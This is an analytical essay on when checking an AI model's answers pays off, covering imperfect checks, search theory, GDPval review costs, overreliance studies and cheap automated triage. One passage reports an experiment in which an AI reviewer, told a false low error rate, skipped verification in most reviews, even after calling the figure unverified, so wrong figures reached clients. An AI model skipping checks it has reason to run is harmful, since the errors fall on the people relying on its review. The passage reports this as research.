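Now suppose the check exposes only a share k of wrong answers. The website may list a filter for the right model of machine that doesn't fit units built before a certain year. If the owner checks, a right answer still saves s and a wrong answer that the check catches still saves nothing. A wrong answer that passes is a silent error and leaves the owner worse off by M − s. Checking is then worth

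ps − (1 − p)(1 − k)(M − s) − c.

Kuhle gives the same expression in a footnote, for a reader whose verification sometimes misses errors. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the threshold

t = 1 − (s − c)/(ks + (1 − k)M).

With k = 1 the denominator is s, and t is c/s as before. With k = 0 the denominator is M, and t is 1 − (s − c)/M, slightly above the threshold without a check because the owner spends c on a check that catches nothing. The owner can skip the check, so the threshold for answering is the lower of t and 1 − s/M. The check lowers the threshold only if c is less than ks(1 − s/M), which is the earlier limit multiplied by the catch rate. For the filter, a one-minute check has to catch more than one in nine wrong numbers.

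The table gives t for the filter at three prices, with the highest price at which the check is still worth having.

| Catch rate k | Free check | c = 1 | c = 3 | Highest useful price (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 8.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 4.5 |

A check that misses one error in twenty raises the threshold to 0.38, from 0.10 with a perfect check. Making a check faster lowers the threshold much less than making it more accurate. An instant check that catches 80% of errors gives a threshold of 0.64, while a four-minute check that catches 95% gives 0.59.

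Making a check faster can never save the user more than the time the check takes. A better catch rate prevents silent errors, so its benefit grows with M. Each extra percentage point of k is worth (1 − p)(M − s)/100. At 70% confidence this is 0.27 minutes for the filter, or about 16 seconds, so raising the catch rate by ten points would justify a check that takes two minutes longer. With the lift's loss of 100,000 minutes, each point is worth about five hours. A one-minute check that exposed 99% of wrong weight limits would leave the threshold at 0.991, and making that check instant would lower it only to 0.990. If the one-minute check caught 99.9% of them, the threshold would be 0.92, and at 99.99% it would be 0.55.

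The same result follows from how confident the owner should be in an answer that has passed. Out of all answers, a share p are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)(1 − k) are wrong and pass, so the confidence in a passed answer is p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − k)). A passed answer still has to reach the threshold for acting without any further check, 1 − s/M, which is 90% here. With k = 0.8, an answer that starts at 64.3% rises to 90% if it passes, which is why 0.64 appears in the table for a free check.

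Imperfect checks stop being useful when the stakes are high enough. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that act on stored memories, analyses a check that is equally likely to give the right verdict whether the stored premise is true or false. The agent loses M if it acts on a false premise and s if it abstains. Suppose a premise is 70% likely to be true, a one-minute check is right 90% of the time, and s is 10 minutes. The agent should act without checking if M is below about 16 minutes, check if M is between 16 and 187 minutes, and abstain without checking if M is higher, because a premise that passes the check would still be false 4.5% of the time. With a perfect check, the agent should check however large M gets, as long as the time the check takes, c, is less than ps, where p is the probability that the premise is true.

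The check in that preprint also rejects some true premises, which the formula for t leaves out. This matters little for a filter. The owner loses ten minutes each time the website rejects a right number, but ninety each time it accepts a wrong one. If it rejects one right number in ten, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.56 with k = 0.9 and c = 1. These false rejections would matter more if the fallback were slow and errors did little harm.

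### Several guesses

A quick check also lets the user try more than one answer. The user trying to recall a film needs ten minutes to find the title another way, but only twelve seconds to check a suggested title by looking at the poster and cast, so s = 10 and c = 0.2. Suppose each title the model suggests has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the user stops at the first right one.

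The chance that at least one of n titles is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each check succeeds with probability p, so the average number of successes is p times the average number of checks. Since the user stops at the first success, the average number of successes is simply the chance of finding the title. The average number of checks is therefore (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, and the value of n tries is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)(s − c/p).

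Here s − c/p is 10 − 2 = 8 minutes.

| Tries allowed | Chance of finding the title | Average number of checks | Minutes saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 88% | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 10 | 8.0 |

A single guess with a 10% chance of being right is barely worth reading, but ten of them save the user about half the time that the fallback takes. Guesses save time on average only if p, the chance that each one is right, is greater than c/s, where c is the time it takes to check a guess and s is the time the fallback takes. This threshold is the same however many guesses the user checks, and if p is below it, each extra guess loses more time on average.

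In practice the tries are rarely independent. A model that has misunderstood the question will fail every time. Suppose that for half of the questions each try has a 20% chance of being right, and for the other half the model can't find the film at all. The average chance is still 10%, but ten tries now save 3.0 minutes instead of 5.2. After ten failures, the question is probably one the model can't answer. The chance that the next title is right is then below c/s, which is 2%, so the user should stop.

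Dependence between guesses can also help. If the model lists ten different titles and one of them is certainly right, each failed check makes the remaining titles more likely to be right. The user finds the film after five or six checks on average and saves about 8.9 minutes.

### Pandora's boxes

Economists call this a search problem. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines Pandora facing closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. For each box, she knows the probabilities of the possible rewards and must pay a fee to open it. She can stop at any point and keep either the best reward she has found or a fallback that is always available.

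Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price", the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when she holds a reward above the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she can rank the boxes without working through all possible sequences.

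If a box holds a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, its reservation price z satisfies c = p(R − z), because Pandora pays c to open it for a chance p of gaining R − z. So z = R − c/p. With R = s, this is the second factor in the formula for several guesses. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a later result by Kleinberg and colleagues that explains why the reservation price appears there. The best policy's average payoff after fees equals what Pandora would get on average if opening were free but no box could pay more than its reservation price. For n equal guesses, this capped payoff is s − c/p if any of them is right and zero otherwise.

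Weitzman's rule also gives the order for trying guesses. If all of them would save the same amount, the user should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per minute of checking. A title with a 10% chance of being right that takes twelve seconds to check comes before one with a 30% chance that takes a full minute.

When the rewards differ, it can be best to start with the option that is worth less on average. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop one or both of two technologies, though it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 55 or 100 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Ignoring interest, as Beyhaghi and Cai do, alpha is worth 62.5 on average after its cost and omega only 28. But alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140, so a firm that can try both should start with omega.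 If omega succeeds, the firm can stop, and if it fails, the firm can still develop alpha. Similarly, someone with two suggestions for speeding up a slow computer may do best to test the less likely one first if it would save far more time.

In Weitzman's Pandora problem, the searcher can't take a box without opening it, which is like being able to check a guess or ignore it but not use it unchecked. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) removes that restriction. With a single box, the best choice depends on the reservation price and a "backup value", the outside option at which the searcher is indifferent between opening the box and taking it unopened. The searcher takes the outside option if it is above the reservation price, takes the box unopened if the outside option is below the backup value, and opens the box if it is in between. For a guess, the outside option is the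 fallback, worth zero. The reservation price is s − c/p and the backup value is c/(1 − p) − (M − s). Setting each to zero gives the filter's two cutoffs again.

With more than one box, the option to take a box unopened can change which one to open first. Doval's example is a student with offers from two universities and no attractive alternative. University A will turn out to be worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and B will be worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Visiting either one costs 0.25. Under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first, but if the student may accept an offer without visiting, it is better to visit B first. If B is worth nothing, the student accepts A unseen, and if B is worth 3, the student visits A and chooses the better one. Similarly, a programmer with a dependable but clumsy fix and an elegant one that may not work can test the elegant fix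 first and, if it fails, use the dependable one untested.

No simple ranking solves this version in general. Beyhaghi and Cai report a proof that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly when there are many boxes. They also report that a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to open and which to take unopened can always get at least 80% of the best possible payoff.

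### Reviewing a model's professional work

OpenAI has used the formula for repeated guesses, with different symbols, to estimate how much time its models could save professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks, such as preparing documents, spreadsheets and slides, from people in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with the expert's without being told which was which. An expert needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes.

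Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who has the model attempt a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. Let H be the expert's time for the task, R the review time, T the model's own time and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work. The average time is then

T + R + (1 − w)H.

Subtracting this from H gives wH − (T + R). This is ps − c, where the confidence p is w, the saving s is H and the checking cost c is T + R. The paper also covers an expert who asks for new attempts before doing the task themselves. The time saved is then (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)(H − (T + R)/w), which is the formula for n guesses.

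| Model | Work preferred to the expert's | Speed-up without review | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Without review, GPT-4o appears to save the most time of the four models. When experts review its work, it slows them down, and repeated attempts more than double the time per task. Using a model with review saves time only if the model's success rate exceeds the cutoff c/s. Reviewing takes 109 minutes and doing the task takes 404, so the cutoff is about 27% or 28% once the model's own few minutes are included. GPT-4o is far below that and o4-mini is just above it.

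With GPT-5, an expert saves about 44 minutes per task with one attempt and 113 with repeated attempts. The second figure assumes that each new attempt has the same 39% chance of success, even after several failures. Patwardhan and colleagues think the figure is too low, because a professional would adjust the request after each failure and review faster with practice. But some tasks may be impossible for the model, like the hopeless film questions above, which would make the figure too high.

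Redoing the task from scratch is also a harsh assumption. When other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to an expert, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. An expert could use such work as it is or repair it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore varies the repair time from zero to the time a full redo takes, which puts GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit depends only on the time spent generating and reviewing the work, so even a model that never failed couldn't exceed it unless review became faster.

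As Lijo notes, GDPval's calculation also assumes that review is perfect. If experts instead missed one unsatisfactory result in ten, about 6% of tasks done with GPT-5 would end in an undetected error. The 44 minutes saved would disappear if each of these errors left the user 12 hours worse off than doing the task unaided. Most of GPT-5's failures would do much less damage, but the experts rated about 3% of these failures catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues say their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

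### What the cutoffs take for granted

All these results assume that p is known. Weitzman's Pandora knows the odds for every box, but a model's user doesn't, and often can't get them from the model. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies Weitzman's problem to a model that generates several answers and keeps the best. The distribution of the answers' quality is implicit in the model, so the user can learn about it only by generating answers. The paper concludes that no single stopping rule can stay within a fixed distance of the best rule for every possible distribution.

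In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied the same difficulty in models that can either commit to an answer or gather information first. In one test, a prize was in one of several boxes, and each look inside a box reduced the prize. A small model could follow the best policy when the researchers supplied the probabilities. On more realistic tasks, models didn't learn when to stop gathering information, even after training. When the researchers asked a model how confident it was about questions on little-known facts, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap to 3 points, and giving the model the corrected estimates improved its decisions.

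Errors in p do less harm when a check is quick and thorough. Suppose the model gives a filter number at 95% confidence, but its real chance of being right is 60%. An owner who can't check will order the part and end up 30 minutes worse off on average than if they had used the diagrams. An owner who can check in a minute should do so whether the chance is 95% or 60%, and will save five minutes on average compared with using the diagrams. The error matters only if it changes what the owner does, for instance if the model gives 99% confidence and the owner skips the check.

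The results also assume that the user chooses the right option. The filter's threshold of 0.1 assumes that the owner checks every answer below 98.9%. An owner who skips the check one time in ten, at random, catches 90% of errors and spends an average of 0.9 minutes checking. Putting these values into the formula for imperfect checks gives a threshold of 0.52. An owner who skips the check half the time needs a threshold of 0.83, not much lower than the threshold for someone who can't check at all. Even if the check is perfect, the right threshold depends heavily on whether people use it.

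Finally, the calculation assumes that the person who spends time checking also loses all the time that a wrong part wastes. If a letting agent orders the filter for a tenant, the agent does the checking, but most of the loss from a wrong part falls on the tenant. Suppose the agent loses only twenty of the hundred minutes and the tenant loses the other eighty. The agent's upper cutoff is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, so at 95% confidence the agent does best to order without checking. On average, this saves the agent half a minute and loses the tenant four minutes.

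## How much checking pays, and how much people do

The filter's threshold of 0.1 holds only for an owner who checks the manufacturer's website whenever that is worthwhile. To tell whether people check enough, we first need to know how much is enough. The website check is either done or not done, but many other checks can last any length of time. A reader can spend two minutes or an hour comparing a report with its sources, and will probably find more errors in an hour.

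### How long a check should last

Lijo, the independent researcher who put bounds on GPT-5's speed-up, treats checking a model's draft as a search for an error. He uses a rule that Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a searcher looks steadily and has no idea where the target is, then until the target is found, each minute is as likely to succeed as the one before. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, so the catch rate after c minutes is k = 1 − e^(−c/5). That is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen.

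An error that the user finds takes ten minutes to repair (s = 10), and one that the user misses takes up 600 minutes later (M = 600), so finding an error saves 590 minutes.

Suppose the user spends the same time checking every draft and is deciding whether to add a minute. An extra minute of checking finds about a fifth of the remaining errors, and each error found saves 590 minutes. The extra minute therefore saves more time than it takes as long as the share of drafts with an undiscovered error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the model is wrong less often than that, checking isn't worth the time at all. If it is wrong more often, the user should keep checking until that share has fallen to 0.85%.

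| Model's error rate | Minutes of checking | Errors caught (k) | Drafts used with an error in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column doesn't change until the model is good enough to use unchecked. Until then, a careful user with a better model checks for less time and finishes sooner, but just as many errors get through. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes, whether from 100% to 10% or from 10% to 1%.

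Making errors easier to find reduces the number that get through. If links to the sources halved the average search to 2.5 minutes, the break-even share would fall to 0.42%. Lijo sees this as a formal version of Fok and Weld's argument that verifiability is what makes advice useful. Higher stakes have a similar effect because they make longer checks worthwhile.

### What the result assumes

The result is exact only under strong assumptions. Each draft must contain at most one error that matters, repairs must never introduce new errors, and the user must never mistake a right answer for a wrong one. The user must also count the time other people lose to an error and know how often the model is wrong.

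The search rule matters most. A reader who starts with the most suspicious figures will find errors quickly at first and slowly later. Lijo tried two other search patterns, and with those the share of errors that get through changed as the model improved. It also changes if the user stops at the first error instead of checking for a fixed time. In that case it rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% for a model that is wrong 30% of the time to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

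Some searches also end. Once the washing machine's owner has looked at the list of machines, there is nothing left to check, and if the list is reliable, no error remains. The constant error rate applies to long documents and programs, where a reader can always look again.

The assumption that the user knows the error rate is also demanding. Before skipping the check in Lijo's example, a user should have good evidence that the model is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, the user would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

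### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Suppose a model is wrong 9% of the time and its user believes the figure is 0.9%. The user checks each draft for about 20 seconds when 12 minutes would be right, which saves 11.5 minutes. But 8.5% of drafts then go out with an error, ten times as many as with 12 minutes of checking. The user loses an average of 45 minutes per draft to the extra errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

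If the user instead believes the model is wrong 90% of the time, they check for 23 minutes. The extra 11.5 minutes of checking prevent errors that would have taken 4.5 minutes per draft, so the net loss is 7 minutes. Underestimating the model's error rate by a factor of ten loses almost five times as much time as overestimating it by the same factor. Extra checking can't waste more than the time it takes, and that time grows slowly with the size of the user's mistake, while the loss from missed errors grows in proportion to it.

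Timing the work only until it is handed in suggests the opposite, because the trusting user hands it in soonest and the 45 minutes are lost later, often by somebody else. Lijo proves that, whatever the search rule, a user who underestimates the model's errors never checks longer than a well-informed one and never lets fewer errors through.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of his model on language models that review other models' work. Each draft was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from their quarterly filings. Some drafts had one wrong figure planted in them. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and a full check took nine look-ups. It was told to count each look-up as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 600 minutes. A full check therefore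 takes 27 minutes and is worth doing when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong.

Lijo told the reviewer how often the drafts were wrong. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. When he said 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in all of them. So checking rose with the error rate, but more abruptly than the model predicts. The experiment couldn't show whether the share of missed errors stays constant, because looking up all nine lines exposed every planted error.

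He then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. None did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in errors. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

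The test used one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs written into the model's instructions, and it provides no direct evidence about people. It does show that a checker able to do the arithmetic can still fail badly if someone gives it the wrong error rate. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the harm came from cases where it didn't look up such a line.

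### Mazes and the effort of checking

The 29 earlier results that Fok and Weld collected came from studies that also differed in other ways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the cost of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied that cost directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. One minus this share is the catch rate that people achieve in practice, regardless of how many errors the check could have caught.

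When people saw only the suggested exit, they could check it only by solving the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as one would expect if they weigh the effort of checking. Other participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze, and a wrong path ran through a wall. Drawing the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest ones, where it saved the most work.

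The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which contains the same information as a drawn path but takes far more effort to follow. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path drawn, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

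Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 participants either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. In a final study, the researchers asked participants how much pay they would give up to have the path drawn for them. They would give up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn path than for written directions.

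These results support half of the premise, that people check more when checking is easier and when a right answer is worth more to them, as the cutoffs in the previous section require. They don't show that people check as much as they should. Mazes are also a favourable case, because every wrong path contained a visible mistake and participants needed no special knowledge. Most participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so they lost no money by accepting every suggestion.

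### Wrong answers about films

A user who can't or won't check an answer can still choose not to use it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask a language model for advice, and the researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong.

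Study 1a used the live model, and from Study 1b on, participants saw stored wrong answers. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 repeated these terms at every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared without participants asking for it. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

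| Study | Participants | Payment for accuracy | No AI advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Participants with advice answered more questions and got fewer right. Among unpaid participants, those with advice were right on 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some of those with advice must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right. In Study 2, unpaid participants' average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

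Under these payment terms L is 1, so answering pays only when confidence is above 50%. In Study 3, paid participants with advice answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, an average loss of six cents per question. Those without advice lost about half a cent per question, while declining every question would have lost nothing.

Study 4 shows most clearly how many errors people stopped, because everyone in the advice groups saw a wrong answer to every question. Unpaid participants ended up with a right answer or none on only 8% of the questions. Payment raised this to 21%, so stakes mattered here too, but paid participants still ended up with a wrong answer on about four in five questions.

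Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere. Online participants could presumably have searched for pictures from the films, but with ten cents at stake and a base payment of 30 pence, a search of several minutes was hardly worthwhile. The low catch rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a building manager would check a weight limit. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for the fall in "I don't know" answers, since declining takes no longer than copying an answer.

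The advice was also wrong by design, which makes following it look worse than it would with an ordinary model. Some newer models answered several of the same questions correctly when the researchers tried them. People used to getting good answers may reasonably follow a confident one, and nothing in the experiment indicated that this source was different. No one has tested whether the willingness to decline would fall as far with advice that is usually right.

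### Consultants and developers

People doing their own jobs have more reason to check. Lijo reanalyses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but was chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Those who also had an overview of how to write prompts took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate shows that the model was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 48 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without it.

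The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have known its limits and cared little about a task in an experiment. The published data fit both explanations. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling some consultants the model's true error rate, as Lijo did with his AI reviewers.

Programmers working on real software have more at stake. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. That time includes reviewing and correcting what the model wrote.

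Other people do part of the checking when they review a change before it enters the project. Lijo finds that developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after this review when they had used AI, and 9.7 minutes when they hadn't. This could mean that more errors slipped past the developers when they used AI, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The developers also misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. This matters for the premise because, to decide whether to check, a user needs a rough idea of c and of the time the answer saves. If experts doing familiar work can be wrong about whether the tool saves time, experience alone may not teach people how much checking is worthwhile.

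METR's trial is out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed. In a follow-up with newer tools that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR regards them as unreliable, mainly because more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of developers also said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers also worked on something else while the AI was running, which made the time per task hard to measure. It therefore isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from better answers and how much from shorter checks.

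### When users check only some of the time

Opening the sources that a chatbot cites is probably the most common check available to its users, but none of these experiments measured how often people do it. We can still work out how much that frequency would matter.

Suppose a user asks for a statistic that would take 20 minutes to find without the model, and using a wrong figure would lose them 200 minutes. Opening the cited source takes one minute and exposes 95% of wrong figures. If users open the source for only a random fraction of answers, k and c shrink in proportion to that fraction, as they did for the owner who sometimes skips the website. The formula for imperfect checks then gives these thresholds.

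| Share of answers checked | Effective catch rate | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.90 |

The first lapses do most of the damage. Skipping one check in five already doubles the threshold.

The same numbers apply if some users always check and others never do. If the figure is 70% likely to be right, a user who opens the source saves an average of 10.3 minutes compared with finding the statistic alone, while a user who trusts the figure without checking loses 40. One trusting user cancels the gains of about four careful ones, so a developer who can't tell them apart should offer the guess only if at least about 80% of users check.

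Assuming that users skip checks at random is a simplification. Their lapses would do less harm than random ones if they mainly skipped answers that are almost certainly right, and more harm if they skipped answers that are hard to check. The maze studies suggest that people do skip checks when checking is hard. Users also need to know which answers are doubtful, and confidence labels are one way to tell them.

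### Letting a cheap test choose

Another remedy is to run a quick automatic test on every answer and use the result to decide which ones need checking by a person or a slower tool. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement. The quick test gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the system accepts the answer, rejects it, or sends it to the slower check, whose result the paper treats as final.

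They prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best policy has two cutoffs. The system should reject answers below the lower cutoff, accept those above the upper one and check the rest. The filter's owner faced the same choice. If we price mistakes as we did for the filter, the cutoffs are again c/s and 1 − c/(M − s), with the test's score as the confidence.

A useful test is calibrated and also *sharp*, meaning that many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. A test that gave every answer a score of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of the answers were right, but it wouldn't change any decision.

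For example, suppose the user of the statistic has 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and a thorough, error-free check takes five minutes per answer. The 70% accuracy falls between the cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.97, so without a quicker test every answer needs the thorough check, which takes 500 minutes in total. Now suppose an automatic test sorts the answers into three groups.

| Group | Right answers | Best action | Net minutes saved |
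|---|---|---|---|
| 40 answers scored 0.99 | 39.6 | Accept | 720 |
| 40 answers scored 0.71 | 28.4 | Check | 368 |
| 20 answers scored 0.10 | 2 | Reject | 0 |

The total is 1,088 minutes, compared with 900 if the user checks everything. The whole arrangement works like a single check that takes two minutes per answer and catches nearly 99% of errors, but it also discards two right answers.

Real scores are often badly calibrated and the questions change over time, so Kiyani and colleagues add a method that adjusts the cutoffs as it runs. The developer sets what share of wrong answers the system may accept and what share of right answers it may reject. When the costly check finds a wrong answer, the method raises the upper cutoff if the cheap test scored that answer above it, and otherwise lowers the cutoff slightly. The lower cutoff moves by a similar rule.

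This needs occasional spot checks on answers the system would have accepted anyway, because otherwise it could never detect that a high score was wrong. Likewise, a user who never checks confident answers can't discover that the model is overconfident.

The method keeps both kinds of error close to their targets over time without assuming anything about the questions, the model or the cheap test. A 5% limit on accepted errors amounts to a catch rate of about 0.95. In experiments on mathematics and puzzles, Kiyani and colleagues report reliability comparable to checking everything, at a much lower cost. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap tests, because a test that suits easy questions may be overconfident on hard ones. The system learns from past results which test to use, and also considers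 whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. Hajihashemi and Shen report higher accuracy at lower cost than with any single test.

Both papers assume that the slower check happens whenever the system requests it. A program will run the check, but a person may skip it. Suppose the system passes the 40 doubtful statistics to users who check half of them and use the rest unchecked. Those 40 answers then lose 576 minutes instead of saving 368, and the total saving falls from 1,088 minutes to 144. The system would save more time, 720 minutes, by accepting the 40 answers with high scores and withholding all the others.

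## Telling users which answers to check

In an ordinary chat, nobody separates the reliable answers from the doubtful ones before the user reads them. Whether to ignore, check or trust an answer depends on p, so the user needs at least a rough idea of p for each answer. If a model gives a guess in the same tone as an answer that is almost certainly right, the user can only apply the average p to both.

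### Sixty sound answers and forty guesses

Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions. As with the washing-machine filter, s = 10 minutes and M = 100, and a check exposes every wrong answer. The model's answer is 99% likely to be right on each of 60 questions and 20% likely to be right on each of the other 40. These numbers are all illustrative.

First suppose that the model marks its guesses and that a check takes a minute and a half. The user should trust the sound answers without checking them, which saves an average of 9 minutes each after allowing for the one in a hundred that is wrong. Checking them would save only 8.4 minutes each. A guess saves 10 minutes one time in five and takes 1.5 minutes to check, so checking one saves half a minute on average. The total saving is 60 × 9 + 40 × 0.5 = 560 minutes. The marked guesses add something as long as c is below 2 minutes, the point at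 which c/s reaches the one in five chance that a guess is right.

If the model leaves its guesses unmarked, an answer picked at random is 67.4% likely to be right. Using all 100 answers unchecked would leave the user 2,260 minutes worse off than the fallback, so the user has to check everything, which saves 674 − 150 = 524 minutes. Checking the guesses still gains 20 minutes. But the 60 checks on the sound answers take 90 minutes and prevent errors that would have lost only 54, so the sound answers save 36 minutes less than they would unchecked. A model that answered "I don't know" to the 40 hard questions would have saved the user 540 minutes.

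If the guesses are unmarked, the total is 674 − 100c, which exceeds 540 only when c is below 1.34 minutes. When a check takes between 1.34 and 2 minutes, the 40 guesses help users only if they are marked, and otherwise leave them worse off.

The harm from unmarked guesses grows as checking gets slower. If a check takes seven minutes, a user with unmarked guesses does best to ignore the model, so its 60 sound answers save no time. If the model abstained on the hard questions, those answers would still save 540 minutes. Marking guesses makes no difference when a check takes less than 0.9 minutes, because a careful user would check even the sound answers.

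### Marks, lists and sources

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that besides answering or abstaining, a model can give an answer in words that match its confidence, as a good doctor separates a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. They add that hedging every answer equally carries no information. In the example, it would leave the user checking everything.

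Most simply, a model can give one answer and mark it as a guess. It could also offer a ranked list of candidates, or give a source with each answer so that users can check it faster.

Suppose the model lists three candidates for each hard question, with 20%, 15% and 10% chances of being correct, and the user checks them in order. If the first fails, the chance of the second rises to 0.15/0.80, or about 19%. If the second also fails, the chance of the third rises to 0.10/0.65, or about 15.4%. Both are above c/s (15%), so the whole list is worth checking, though the third candidate adds almost nothing. A fourth with an initial chance of 5% would have only a 9% chance by the time the user reached it, so the list should stop at three.

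Suppose the model can link every answer to the right passage in its source, and that the link cuts the time to check an answer from 1.5 minutes to 0.5.

| What the model does | Minutes saved on the 60 sound answers | Minutes saved on the 40 hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unmarked guesses | 504 | 20 | 524 |
| Abstains on the hard questions | 540 | 0 | 540 |
| Gives marked guesses | 540 | 20 | 560 |
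| Gives marked lists of three | 540 | 33 | 573 |
| Gives every answer with a source | 564 | 60 | 624 |

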